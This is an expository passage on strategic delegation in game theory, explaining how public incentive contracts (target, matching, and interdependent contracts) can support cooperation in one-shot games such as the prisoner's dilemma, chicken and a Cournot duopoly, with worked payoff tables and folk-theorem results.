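# Public delegation contracts as a way to cooperate in one-shot games

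## What is an observable delegation contract, and what problem could it solve?

An observable delegation contract is a public, binding agreement in which a player in a strategic situation, called the principal, hires an agent to act in it. The agent chooses the action, and the principal lives with the outcome. The contract fixes in advance what the agent earns for each outcome. Because everyone can read the contract before the agent acts, they can work out what the agent has reason to do. Owners who pay managers and clients who hire lawyers delegate in roughly this way. Strategic delegation, a branch of game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), examines what a principal can gain by using such a contract to change what other people expect.

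One possible gain from an observable delegation contract is cooperation between self-interested players who would otherwise miss an outcome they all prefer. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem.

### The dilemma and the usual ways out

Two players, Row and Column, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
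|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other does. Row's best reply to cooperation is to defect, since 5 is more than 3, and Row's best reply to defection is also to defect, since 1 is more than 0. The same is true for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The only one in this game is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 1. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the basic reason for taking the concept seriously. If all the players believed a forecast that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would rationally do something else, so they could not all go on believing it. For example, if Row believed a forecast of mutual cooperation,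 Row would defect to get 5.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no player can gain without another losing. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, since both players would gain by moving to 3, 3. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player gets 0. Ruling out those two requires a minimum payoff for each player. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard minimum, under which a payoff is individually rational if it is at least min max *u*, the most a player can secure when the other side picks its strategy to minimize that player's payoff. In the dilemma, the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row can then still get 1 by defecting too. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the minimum is 1 for each player, and mutual cooperation is the only cell of the table that is both Pareto-efficient and individually rational for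 both.

The usual way to reach mutual cooperation is to repeat the game. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who defects gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is at least one half. In a one-shot game δ is zero, and there is no later round in which to punish a defector. In *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) noted that people can sometimes create later rounds by splitting a single transaction into a series of small ones, though this works only if the transaction can be divided.

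A player who promises to cooperate does worse, whether or not the other player has promised too. Suppose Row posts a bond of 3 and forfeits it on defecting. Defection now gives Row 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperation still gives 3 and 0, so Row will certainly cooperate. Column sees this and defects, which gives Column 5 instead of 3. Row ends up with 0, but would have had 1 without the bond. If Column has already posted a bond, Row gets 5 by not posting one and only 3 by posting one. The choice between posting and not posting a bond is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs. Schelling likewise concluded, for a game of this form, that only a pair of promises can be effective when the players choose simultaneously.

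A conditional promise does better, at least when the players move in turn. Suppose Column moves first, and Row binds herself to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect otherwise. Column then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column cooperates. In the simultaneous game, Row cannot make the promise in this form, because she cannot see Column's action before choosing her own. But she may be able to see Column's commitments in time. A conditional commitment here means a binding rule whose action depends on what the other side has committed to.

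Two players who can sign an enforceable agreement with each other can cooperate without difficulty, because neither is bound unless both sign. Delegation matters for players who cannot make such an agreement but can each sign a contract with a third party.

### Schelling's agent

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described two ways an agent can strengthen a bargainer's power to commit. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see that they are. Or the principal can use an agent with its own incentives, such as a car insurance company. A private citizen's threat to sue over one accident is not very convincing, but the company's threat is more convincing because it has a reputation to maintain in future accidents. A citizen who plays only once can gain that credibility by letting the company handle the claim.

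Schelling later gave a numerical example of the second method. In the game below, Column moves first, and Row moves after seeing Column's choice. The number in brackets is a bystander's payoff.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | 5, 3 (bystander 2) | 0, 2 (bystander 1) |
| **Row plays ii** | 0, 4 (bystander 1) | 1, 5 (bystander 0) |

If Row keeps the move, Row will answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and plays II, which leaves Row with 1 and Column with 5. Suppose Row instead hands the move irreversibly to the bystander. The bystander prefers i whatever Column does (2 against 1 if Column plays I, 1 against 0 if Column plays II). Column therefore gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so Column plays I and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the bystander's 2 herself, she would keep 3, which is still better than 1.

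Row's preferences have not changed. She gains because Column expects different behaviour from the person who now moves in her place. Column's payoff, however, falls from 5 to 3. The 1956 essay was explicitly about situations in which more for one side means less for the other, and the device does not inherently lead to cooperation.

### The delegation game

Later economists turned the idea into a game with two stages, in which the principals choose contracts and the agents then play the original game. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two competing firms whose owners hire managers. With their timing, the prisoner's dilemma goes as follows:

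1. Row and Column, now the principals, each offer an agent a contract at the same time. The contract lists a wage for every outcome of the dilemma.
2. Each agent accepts if the expected wage is at least what the agent could earn elsewhere.
3. The contracts become public, so that each agent knows the other's terms as well as their own.
4. The agents simultaneously cooperate or defect, each trying to earn as much as possible under their own contract.
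5. The principals receive the payoffs in the table and pay the wages.

Fershtman and Judd assume that many candidates compete for each job, so an owner never has to pay a manager more than the manager could earn elsewhere. The expected wage bill is therefore constant and does not affect which contract the owner prefers.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. Fershtman and Judd defend it by arguing that firms seldom alter managers' contracts, that rival managers would learn one another's incentives through repeated dealings, and that each owner wants her manager's incentives known. They acknowledge that the appeal to repeated dealings fits a little awkwardly with a model of a single encounter. Players who meet only once would need another way to learn each other's incentives.

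The right solution concept for a game in stages is subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies remain best replies after every possible earlier move, including every choice of contracts. We find it by working backwards. For example, Row could offer an agent a bonus for cooperating whatever Column's agent does, which amounts to an unconditional promise to cooperate, while Column's agent earns a share of Column's payoff. Once these contracts are public, Row's agent cooperates, Column's agent defects, and Row gets 0. Even if Column hinted that her agent would cooperate in return, Row should ignore the hint, because that agent earns more by defecting. Row foresees this and does not offer the contract.

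A small bargaining game in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) shows more clearly what the extra requirement excludes. Player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 5 and 1 if player 2 accepts, or a high offer, which gives them 1 and 5. Rejection gives both nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 offers high because player 2 would reject a low offer. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, since player 2 would accept a low offer to get 1 rather than nothing. Player 2 can make the threat of rejection credible by hiring an agent under a public contract that pays only if the agent rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. Rejecting a low offer is then the agent's best reply, so player 1 offers high, and player 2 comes out ahead as long as the wage and the cost of hiring total less than 4.

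In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) apply the same approach to cooperation. They claim that public contracts can make any Pareto-efficient outcome of a game the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game.

### Four properties of a contract

Discussions of delegation often conflate four properties a contract may have: being binding, being observable, basing pay on the outcome, and having terms that depend on the other side's contract.

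A contract is binding if the parties cannot change or cancel it before the agent acts. It is observable if all the players know its terms by then. In an example from Schelling, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller never hears of the bet, it limits what the buyer can pay but gains him nothing. If she does hear of it, she may offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, in which case the bet was observable but not binding. Koçkesen and Ok treat the two properties as separate assumptions. Their main model has a hidden contract but still rules out renegotiation, meaning any change that principal and agent agree on after signing. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that under certain standard conditions hidden contracts have no commitment effect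 on Nash equilibrium outcomes.

Under an incentive contract, unlike a flat salary, pay depends on the outcome. An outcome of the dilemma is a pair of actions, so the wage of Row's agent can depend on what Column's agent did as well as on her own action. Row's agent still cannot respond to what Column's agent does, because both act at the same time. She can act only on what she expects Column's agent to do, which she infers from that agent's public contract.

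The fourth property, interdependence, is stronger, because it means that a contract's terms refer to the terms of the other side's contract. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers bring their clients 3 each. A client who switches to a tough lawyer, or who appears in person and acts aggressively, gets 1, and one who appears in person and cooperates gets 0. The flexible lawyer responds to the type of representative on the other side, without waiting to see what that representative does. Programs that read each other's code work on a similar principle. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, remarks that most of the literature on public contracts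 excludes such cross-references by an ad hoc assumption, and he gives an example in which allowing them enlarges the set of possible equilibrium outcomes.

### A contract as a choice of preferences

The principal in effect chooses what the agent will want. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) describes a delegation game as one set of strategies *S* and two sets of payoffs, *u* for the agents and *û* for the principals. The agents play the game (*S*, *u*), and their choices determine what the principals receive in (*S*, *û*). Contracts set *u* but do not change *û*, which in the dilemma is the table of 3s, 5s, 1s and 0s. A principal who pays an agent to cooperate with cooperators still has the same preferences as before, and she judges the contract by what it brings her in the original table.

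Fershtman and Judd show that agents' payoffs can differ greatly from their principals', and that this need not benefit the principals. In their model, firm owners care only about profit. Each tells her manager to maximise α times profit plus (1 − α) times sales revenue, and chooses α. Suppose the price equals 40 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. If both managers simply maximise profit, each firm earns 100. If only one owner departs from α = 1, her best choice is α = 0.25. Her manager then produces more, the rival's manager sees the contract and produces less, and her firm earns 112.5 while the rival earns 56.25. But the rival owner can do the same, and in the subgame perfect equilibrium both choose α = 0.4 and each firm earns 72.

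These contracts are binding, public and conditional on results, and they leave both owners worse off than if neither had used them. When firms set prices instead of quantities, the distortion is reversed, and owners pay their managers to keep sales low so that rivals will raise their prices too. In both cases a manager's pay depends only on his own firm's results. Fershtman and Judd left out the competitor's results partly because a firm knows less about them, and partly because paying a manager to raise a competitor's profits could be illegal as a device for collusion.

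## How can an incentive contract make cooperation an equilibrium?

Unlike the contracts in Fershtman and Judd's duopoly, a contract that supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma must make an agent willing to cooperate if she expects the other agent to cooperate, and make her defect if she expects the other to defect.

An incentive contract can make cooperation an equilibrium by paying a wage that depends on both agents' actions, without referring to the other side's contract. The target contract and the matching contract are two such contracts. In the tables below, one unit of wages is worth a thousandth of a unit of the principals' payoffs, so the principals can ignore the cost. We first assume that the agents care only about their wages.

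### The target contract

Fershtman and colleagues use a target contract, in which the agent's pay rises with the principal's payoff until that payoff reaches a target, then stays level. According to Merzoni's *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (2008), the target is the payoff the principal gets when the principals' joint payoff is highest. In the dilemma, the joint payoff is 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Each principal's target is therefore 3, and an agent whose principal gets 5 still earns only 3.

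| Agents' wages under target contracts | Column's agent cooperates | Column's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table is the original with each 5 replaced by a 3. If Column's agent cooperates, Row's agent earns 3 from either action, so it gains nothing by defecting. The same is true for Column's agent, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium between the agents, and each principal gets 3.

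Suppose Row deviates by paying her agent only for defecting. Column's agent reads the contract and expects Row's agent to defect. She would earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects, and Row gets 1 instead of 3.

To find Row's best deviation, we only need to look at how Column's agent replies, rather than check every other contract Row could offer. This follows from a result that Polo and Tedeschi prove in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* and call the Stackelberg Property. In equilibrium, each principal gets the outcome she likes best among those consistent with the rival agent's best replies. If she preferred another such outcome, she could get it by paying her own agent a little extra for the action it requires.

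Polo and Tedeschi's theorem is about actions on a continuous scale. In the dilemma, the probability *p* that Row's agent cooperates can play that role. Under the target contract, Column's agent expects to earn 3*p* by cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) by defecting. Defecting is strictly better unless *p* is exactly 1. There are then two cases:

- If Row's agent is certain to cooperate, Row gets at most 3.
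- If there is any chance that Row's agent will defect, Column's agent defects for certain, and Row gets at most 1.

Therefore, no contract can give Row more than 3, whichever equilibrium the agents play. The target contract is also safe for Column to sign. If Row's agent might defect, Column's agent defects and Column gets at least 1. If Row's agent is certain to cooperate, Column gets at least 3.

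### The indifferent agent

The target contract is flawed because defection weakly dominates cooperation. Defecting never earns an agent less than cooperating, and it earns more if there is any chance that the other agent will defect. An agent who is 99% confident that the other will cooperate expects 2.97 from cooperating and 2.98 from defecting, so she defects. Both agents cooperate only if each is certain that the other will, and then chooses to cooperate even though defecting would earn her just as much.

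Any private interest can break the tie. Suppose cooperating takes extra effort, and the agent would give up 0.1 of a wage unit to avoid it, which is only one ten-thousandth of a unit of the principals' payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2.9 to her, while defecting is worth 3. Defection becomes strictly dominant, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect. Higher wages do not help, because an agent facing a cooperator would still be paid the same whether she cooperated or defected.

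Merzoni argues that the 1991 result would not hold under moral hazard (roughly, when the agent has interests of her own and the principal cannot dictate her choice), because target contracts pay the same for a wide range of actions. In the duopoly from the previous section, the two firms' joint profit is highest when each produces 7.5 and earns 112.5. If the target is 112.5 and the rival produces 7.5, a manager earns the same wage from any output between 7.5 and 15. At 15, the manager's firm still earns 112.5, but the rival's profit falls to 56.25.

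The objection seems right to me only when the agent's private interest runs against cooperation. In Merzoni's model, managers dislike effort, and effort increases with output. A manager who mildly disliked effort would choose 7.5, the cooperative end of the range, while one who enjoyed running a large firm would choose 15. In the dilemma, the objection likewise depends on which action is more trouble for the agent.

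Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between two agents with target contracts, because an agent who expects the other to defect earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. With these contracts, the uniqueness that Fershtman and colleagues claim requires a further assumption about how agents coordinate. It would be enough to assume that agents never settle on an equilibrium when another one gives them both more. They would then choose the equilibrium in which each earns 3 over the one in which each earns 1.

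An incentive contract can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium while leaving mutual defection as another. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a single benevolent principal pays both players of a prisoner's dilemma. If the principal pays just enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who expects the other to cooperate. The example's more robust solution is to make cooperation dominant, so that each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does.

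Row and Column cannot use that solution because they are separate principals, and each would exploit an unconditional promise by the other. Each agent therefore has to answer defection with defection, and two agents who do this can always get stuck defecting against each other.

### The matching contract

A matching contract removes the tie. It gives the agent a payment of 1 if the two agents take the same action and 0 otherwise.

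| Agents' wages under matching contracts | Column's agent cooperates | Column's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row's agent defects** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now a strict equilibrium, which means that either agent would do worse by defecting alone. Row's agent cooperates as long as she thinks Column's agent is more likely to cooperate than not. Subtracting 0.1 for the effort of cooperating makes little difference, since when the other agent cooperates, cooperating is still worth 0.9 and defecting is worth nothing.

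Mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium, and it pays the agents the same amount. We therefore can't predict cooperation by assuming that agents choose the equilibrium that is better for both of them. The agents need another reason to expect each other to cooperate, such as a conversation beforehand or a shared understanding of why their principals signed these contracts.

Kalai and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity when two players bind themselves to match each other's action, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the commitments. If one player is bound to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome fits. Incentive contracts do not lead to this contradiction, because the agents remain free to choose and can choose at random. (Commitments that refer to each other directly need more care, and a later section deals with them.)

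Suppose, then, that Column keeps the matching contract and Row tries something else.

If Row pays for defection, Row's agent defects, Column's agent does the same, and Row gets 1. This deviation fails for the same reason as it did against the target contract, and ruling it out requires no assumption about coordination.

**Row pays for a mismatch.** Row's agent now earns 1 if the actions differ, while Column's agent earns 1 if they are the same. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because one agent would always gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, each agent randomly cooperates half the time, which leaves the other indifferent between the two actions. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so Row gets an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 9/4, which is less than 3.

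That result depends on Row paying the same for both kinds of mismatch. Suppose she instead pays 4 when her agent is the only one to cooperate and 1 when her agent is the only one to defect. Her agent still has to cooperate half the time, since this is what leaves Column's agent indifferent. But Column's agent now has to cooperate four-fifths of the time. Row's agent then expects 4 × 1/5 from cooperating and 1 × 4/5 from defecting, which are equal. For Row, the calculation is:

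- when her agent cooperates, she gets 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 on average;
- when her agent defects, she gets 5 × 4/5 + 1 × 1/5 = 4.2 on average;
- each happens half the time, so she gets 3.3 overall.

This is more than 3. The agents have no other equilibrium, so Column gets 1.8. A pair of matching contracts is therefore not part of a subgame perfect equilibrium if principals can offer any contract they like.

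Row's contract pays her agent most for the outcome that is worst for Row. This looks perverse, but it makes the agent reluctant to defect unless Column's agent is very likely to cooperate. Row can bring her payoff as close to 4 as she likes by increasing the ratio between the two wages.

**If Row pays a flat wage**, her agent earns the same whatever happens, and the agents' game has many equilibria. In one, Row's agent cooperates half the time and Column's agent always cooperates. Column's agent has no reason to switch, since she has an even chance of a match whichever action she takes. Row gets (3 + 5)/2 = 4. In another equilibrium, both agents defect and Row gets 1.

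The contracts do not determine which of these occurs. A subgame perfect equilibrium can specify that the agents respond to a flat wage by defecting, and if Row believes this, she will not offer one. But this deterrent depends on everyone expecting an agent with no stake in the outcome to choose the action that punishes her own principal.

The table below gives Row's payoff from each deviation. A range means that the agents' game has several equilibria.

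| What Row's contract pays for | Row's payoff if Column has a target contract | Row's payoff if Column has a matching contract |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | 1 | 1 |
| Either mismatch, equally | 0 to 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cooperating alone (4) or defecting alone (1) | 0 to 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Nothing in particular (flat wage) | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 4 |

Against the target contract, Row never gets more than the 3 she would have had by complying.

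### Why the dilemma forces a choice

The target contract deters every deviation but gives the agents no positive reason to cooperate, whereas the matching contract gives them a strong reason to cooperate but leaves some deviations profitable. Both properties follow from how much doubt an agent will tolerate before she defects.

Take any contract for Column's agent that rewards cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Let *g* be what she loses by defecting against a cooperator, and *h* what she loses by cooperating with a defector. She is willing to cooperate if Row's agent cooperates with probability at least

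*p*\* = *h*/(*g* + *h*).

Row would like her agent to defect as often as possible without causing Column's agent to defect. At the limit, Row's agent cooperates with probability *p*\* and Column's agent always cooperates, so Row gets 3*p*\* + 5(1 − *p*\*) = 5 − 2*p*\*. Under the matching contract, *g* and *h* are equal, so *p*\* is one half and Row's payoff at the limit is 4. Under the target contract, *g* is zero, so *p*\* is 1 and her payoff at the limit is 3.

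If *g* is positive, the limit is above 3, and Row can get as close to it as she likes with a lopsided mismatch contract like the one that earned her 3.3. So in the dilemma, no contract that bases pay only on the two actions can both give the agents a strict incentive to cooperate and deter every deviation.

The principals can make the conflict small, though. Suppose both use the target contract but pay 3.01 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then a strict equilibrium, and *p*\* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The most Row can gain by deviating is about 0.02, which could easily be less than the cost of drawing up an unusual contract. The agents also earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, which gives them a reason to expect each other to cooperate.

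The drawback is that the incentive is also small. An agent will still defect if she has slightly more than a 1% doubt about the other agent, or if she values the effort of cooperating at more than 0.01 of a wage unit. Raising all the wages in proportion would let the bonus compensate for more effort, though eventually the principals could no longer ignore the wage bill. It would not change how much doubt she can tolerate, since *p*\* depends only on the ratio of *g* to *h*.

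How serious the problem is depends on what one assumes about the agents:

- **For the target contract**, the strong assumption concerns what happens when both principals comply. Each agent must be certain of the other's cooperation and must break a tie in her principal's favour. After a deviation, it is enough that the agents play some equilibrium.
- **For the matching contract**, compliance requires only that each agent thinks the other more likely to cooperate than to defect. The strong assumptions concern deviations. The agents must respond to a flat wage with an equilibrium that punishes it, and something must rule out lopsided mismatch contracts.

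To make the matching contract work, we could assume that agents never randomize, but we would also have to assume that the principals cannot offer mismatch contracts, perhaps because a law or a standard form limits what they can sign. In any equilibrium with definite actions, Column's agent matches Row's, so Row gets either 3 or 1 and gains nothing by deviating. But if Row offered a mismatch contract, there would be no equilibrium in definite actions, so the first assumption alone does not tell us what would happen.

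Another solution is to let Column's contract depend on Row's contract as well as on the actions. Column's agent could then earn her wage by defecting against any agent whose contract is not on an approved list, so Row would gain nothing from a clever wage schedule. Katz's result uses contracts that depend on each other. He says that, unlike earlier results of this kind, it covers agents whose actions their principals cannot observe.

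The conflict also disappears in some games with more than two actions. Polo and Tedeschi consider managers whose pay depends on their own firm's revenue and costs and on the rival's profit. In the duopoly above, suppose each manager receives a fixed sum plus a share of the amount left after subtracting four times his firm's costs and three times the rival's profit from his firm's revenue. His unique best reply is to produce as much as he expects the rival to produce. If one owner gets her manager to produce *q*, the other firm also produces *q*, and each earns *q*(30 − 2*q*). This is highest at *q* = 7.5, where each earns 112.5, so neither owner can gain by changing her contract. Randomizing output does not help either, because the rival's manager matches the average output.

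This works because output can vary by small amounts. A manager can answer a small increase with an equally small one, whereas an agent in the dilemma can only go from full cooperation to defection. If each manager only matched the other, they could still settle on any equal pair of outputs, so they would need a reason to expect 7.5. Their owners could change the pay rule so that each manager does best by producing 7.5 if his rival does, and slightly more than his rival otherwise. Since two managers cannot each produce more than the other, the only equilibrium is then for both to produce 7.5.

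## Which outcomes can public contracts support?

Economists have extended the results for the dilemma and the duopoly to whole classes of games. Their theorems differ in which outcomes they cover and how much they assume about the agents.

### The 1991 theorem

Taken literally, the claim by Fershtman and colleagues that any Pareto-efficient outcome can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium is too strong. One efficient outcome of the dilemma gives Row 0 and Column 5, but Row can always avoid it by giving her agent a share of her payoff. The agent then defects, so Row gets at least 1. In any game, an agent with this contract plays a best reply for his principal, so no principal has to accept less than her individually rational payoff unless the rules forbid the contract.

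Kalai and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 1991 paper, restate the theorem in a weaker form, for pure strategies (definite actions rather than random choices between actions). In their version, if a game has a pure Nash equilibrium and a pure outcome Pareto-dominates it (at least one player is better off and nobody is worse off), then the payoffs of that outcome can arise at a Nash equilibrium of the game with delegation. They do not mention uniqueness or subgame perfection in this version. Polo and Tedeschi add that the original theorem assumes separable utility, which roughly means that how much a person values money does not depend on the agents' actions.

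The restated theorem is easy to prove if wages can depend on both agents' actions. Call the desired outcome *s*\* and the pure Nash equilibrium *e*. Column promises her agent a fixed wage and withholds it only if Row's agent departs from *s*\* and Column's agent does not respond with Column's part of *e*. Row offers the same contract with the roles reversed. If both agents play *s*\*, both earn the full wage, and neither could earn more.

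Suppose Row offers some other contract. Column's agent is still sure of her wage if she plays her part of *e*, so the agents have an equilibrium in which she does. Against that action, Row can get at most her payoff from *e*, which is no more than her payoff from *s*\*. Row therefore gains nothing by deviating, and the equilibrium that supports *s*\* is subgame perfect. In the dilemma, the original contract withholds the wage only from an agent who cooperates with a defector.

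The condition about dominating a Nash equilibrium excludes some attractive outcomes. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each pure Nash equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Mutual swerving does not Pareto-dominate either equilibrium, because the driver who goes straight gets 4. The restated theorem therefore does not cover mutual swerving, even though it is efficient and gives each driver more than the 1 she can guarantee herself.

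A target contract fails here too. If Row pays her agent only for going straight, Column's agent earns 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves and Row gets 4. But Column could use a contract like the one in the proof, which pays her agent a fixed wage unless her agent swerves while Row's agent goes straight. Column's agent then goes straight if there is any chance that Row's agent will, and Row gets at most 1. If Row's agent is certain to swerve, Row gets at most 3. Row therefore has no profitable deviation, and mutual swerving is an equilibrium outcome.

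The contract works because it makes Column's agent willing to bring about Column's worst outcome. An agent whose wage rose with Column's payoff would not be willing to do this.

### What uniqueness requires

In the duopoly from the earlier sections, joint profit is highest when the firms produce 15 units in total, and every way of splitting the 15 is Pareto-efficient. A delegation game can have at most one unique equilibrium outcome, so making each split the unique outcome would require a different game for each. The obvious candidate for what changes is the list of contracts that principals may offer. Polo and Tedeschi note that the duopoly models of Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) have a unique equilibrium only because they strongly restrict contracts.

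Even a short list may not be enough. Suppose that in the dilemma each principal can offer only the target contract or a share of her own payoff, and that two agents with target contracts always coordinate on cooperation. The principals then face this game:

| | Column offers the target contract | Column offers a share |
|---|---|---|
| **Row offers the target contract** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row offers a share** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

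There is an equilibrium in which both principals offer the target contract, but there is another in which both offer a share, because a principal who expects the other to offer a share gets 1 whatever she does. We could rule out the second equilibrium by assuming that nobody offers a contract that is never better than some other contract and sometimes worse. This assumption is reasonable, but subgame perfection does not imply it.

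In this example, cooperation is the unique outcome only if the list of contracts is restricted, the agents coordinate on the better equilibrium, and the principals avoid weakly dominated contracts. Without these assumptions, it is safer to say only that cooperation is one equilibrium among several.

### Games with no pure equilibrium

The restated theorem does not apply to any outcome of a game that has no pure Nash equilibrium, because there is no such equilibrium for the outcome to dominate. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

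Nothing is lost in this case. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so they cannot both benefit from cooperating. Each player can secure an average of 0 by choosing at random, while every definite outcome leaves one of them with −1.

In other games, the gap lowers the players' payoffs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trend setter who wants to differ from a copier, while the copier wants to match the trend setter. Each can also leave the market to the other.

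| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can hold the other to an average of 2 by choosing between the styles at random. No cell gives both players at least 2, so a theorem about pure outcomes covers none of the cells. But if the players tossed a coin to decide who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average. The 2010 commitment folk theorem covers this outcome by using commitments that refer to each other, which the next section explains.

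### Polo and Tedeschi's folk theorem

A folk theorem is a result that a very large set of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. The best-known ones are about repeated games, where players can punish a defector in later rounds.

A folk theorem for delegation games is easy to prove if agents can be indifferent. Suppose both principals pay a flat wage. Each agent is then willing to do anything, including her part of the desired outcome. If Row offers a different contract, Column's agent is also willing to do whatever hurts Row most. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium and can support any pure outcome that gives both principals their individually rational payoffs. The result is powerful in theory, but the agents have no reason to do what the equilibrium requires of them.

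Polo and Tedeschi prove a version in which the agents do have a reason. They consider two principals with one agent each, and assume that:

- each action is a number from an interval, such as a firm's output;
- each contract can be any function of the two actions, which everyone can observe and a court can verify;
- the contracts are public, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences;
- utility varies smoothly with actions and wages, but need not be separable.

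They call an outcome individually rational if some wage keeps the agent as well off as she would be elsewhere and leaves the principal with no less than either her outside option or her minimum payoff in the game. They prove that, with smooth contracts, every outcome that is individually rational for both sides can occur in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Unlike the 1991 theorem, this one also covers inefficient outcomes. In the duopoly, it supports both the joint maximum and outputs so high that the firms earn almost nothing. Public contracts make cooperation possible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than a worse outcome.

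The proof starts from the Stackelberg Property, named after a model where one firm commits to an output before its rival chooses. The rival's best replies to the leader's possible outputs form a reply curve, and the leader picks the point on it that it prefers. In a delegation game, both principals are leaders at once, and each faces the reply curve of the other's agent.

Each of a principal's indifference curves joins the pairs of actions that she likes equally. At her best point on the rival agent's reply curve, that curve just touches one of her indifference curves. If the two curves crossed, she could move along the reply curve to a point she prefers. In equilibrium, this tangency condition must hold for both principals.

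The condition concerns only the slope of each reply curve at the equilibrium, and a principal has many ways to give her agent's curve the required slope. Polo and Tedeschi build the contract in steps:

1. Its level at the desired outcome gives the agent just enough to accept the job.
2. Its first derivative makes the desired action a candidate for her best reply.
3. Its second derivatives make that action a maximum and set the slope of her reply curve.
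4. Its third derivatives set the curvature, so that the rival principal's tangency point is a maximum for her.

Polo and Tedeschi end their proof by asserting, in one sentence, that a polynomial contract can meet the second-order conditions everywhere, not just near the desired outcome. We can check this directly for the duopoly.

### The duopoly in detail

Let the price be *a* − *b*(*q*₁ + *q*₂), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the firms' outputs, and let each unit cost *c*. Before wages, firm 1 earns *q*₁(*a* − *c* − *bq*₁ − *bq*₂).

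Suppose that when firm 1 produces one more unit, firm 2's manager responds by producing *r* more. A small increase in *q*₁ has two effects on firm 1's profit. The direct effect is *a* − *c* − 2*bq*₁ − *bq*₂ per unit. The rival's response adds −*rbq*₁. Owner 1 is at her best point when these sum to zero, which is the tangency condition:

*r* = (*a* − *c* − 2*bq*₁ − *bq*₂)/(*bq*₁).

If the firms are in the same position, both outputs equal some *q*, and solving for it gives

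*q* = (*a* − *c*)/((3 + *r*)*b*).

Each firm then earns (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*)², in units of (*a* − *c*)²/*b*. The table shows some values.

| Rival's response to one more unit (*r*) | Each firm's output, in units of (*a* − *c*)/*b* | Each firm's profit, in units of (*a* − *c*)²/*b* |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.256 | 0.1249 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.120 |

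In the earlier numerical example, *a* is 40, *b* is 1 and *c* is 10, so one unit of profit in the table is worth 900. The table's values of 0.08, 0.111 and 0.125 correspond to the example's profits of 72, 100 and 112.5.

The row for *r* = 0 shows the outcome without delegation, in which each owner takes the other's output as given. The owners get the same outcome if each contract commits a manager to a fixed output, because such a manager does not respond to anything.

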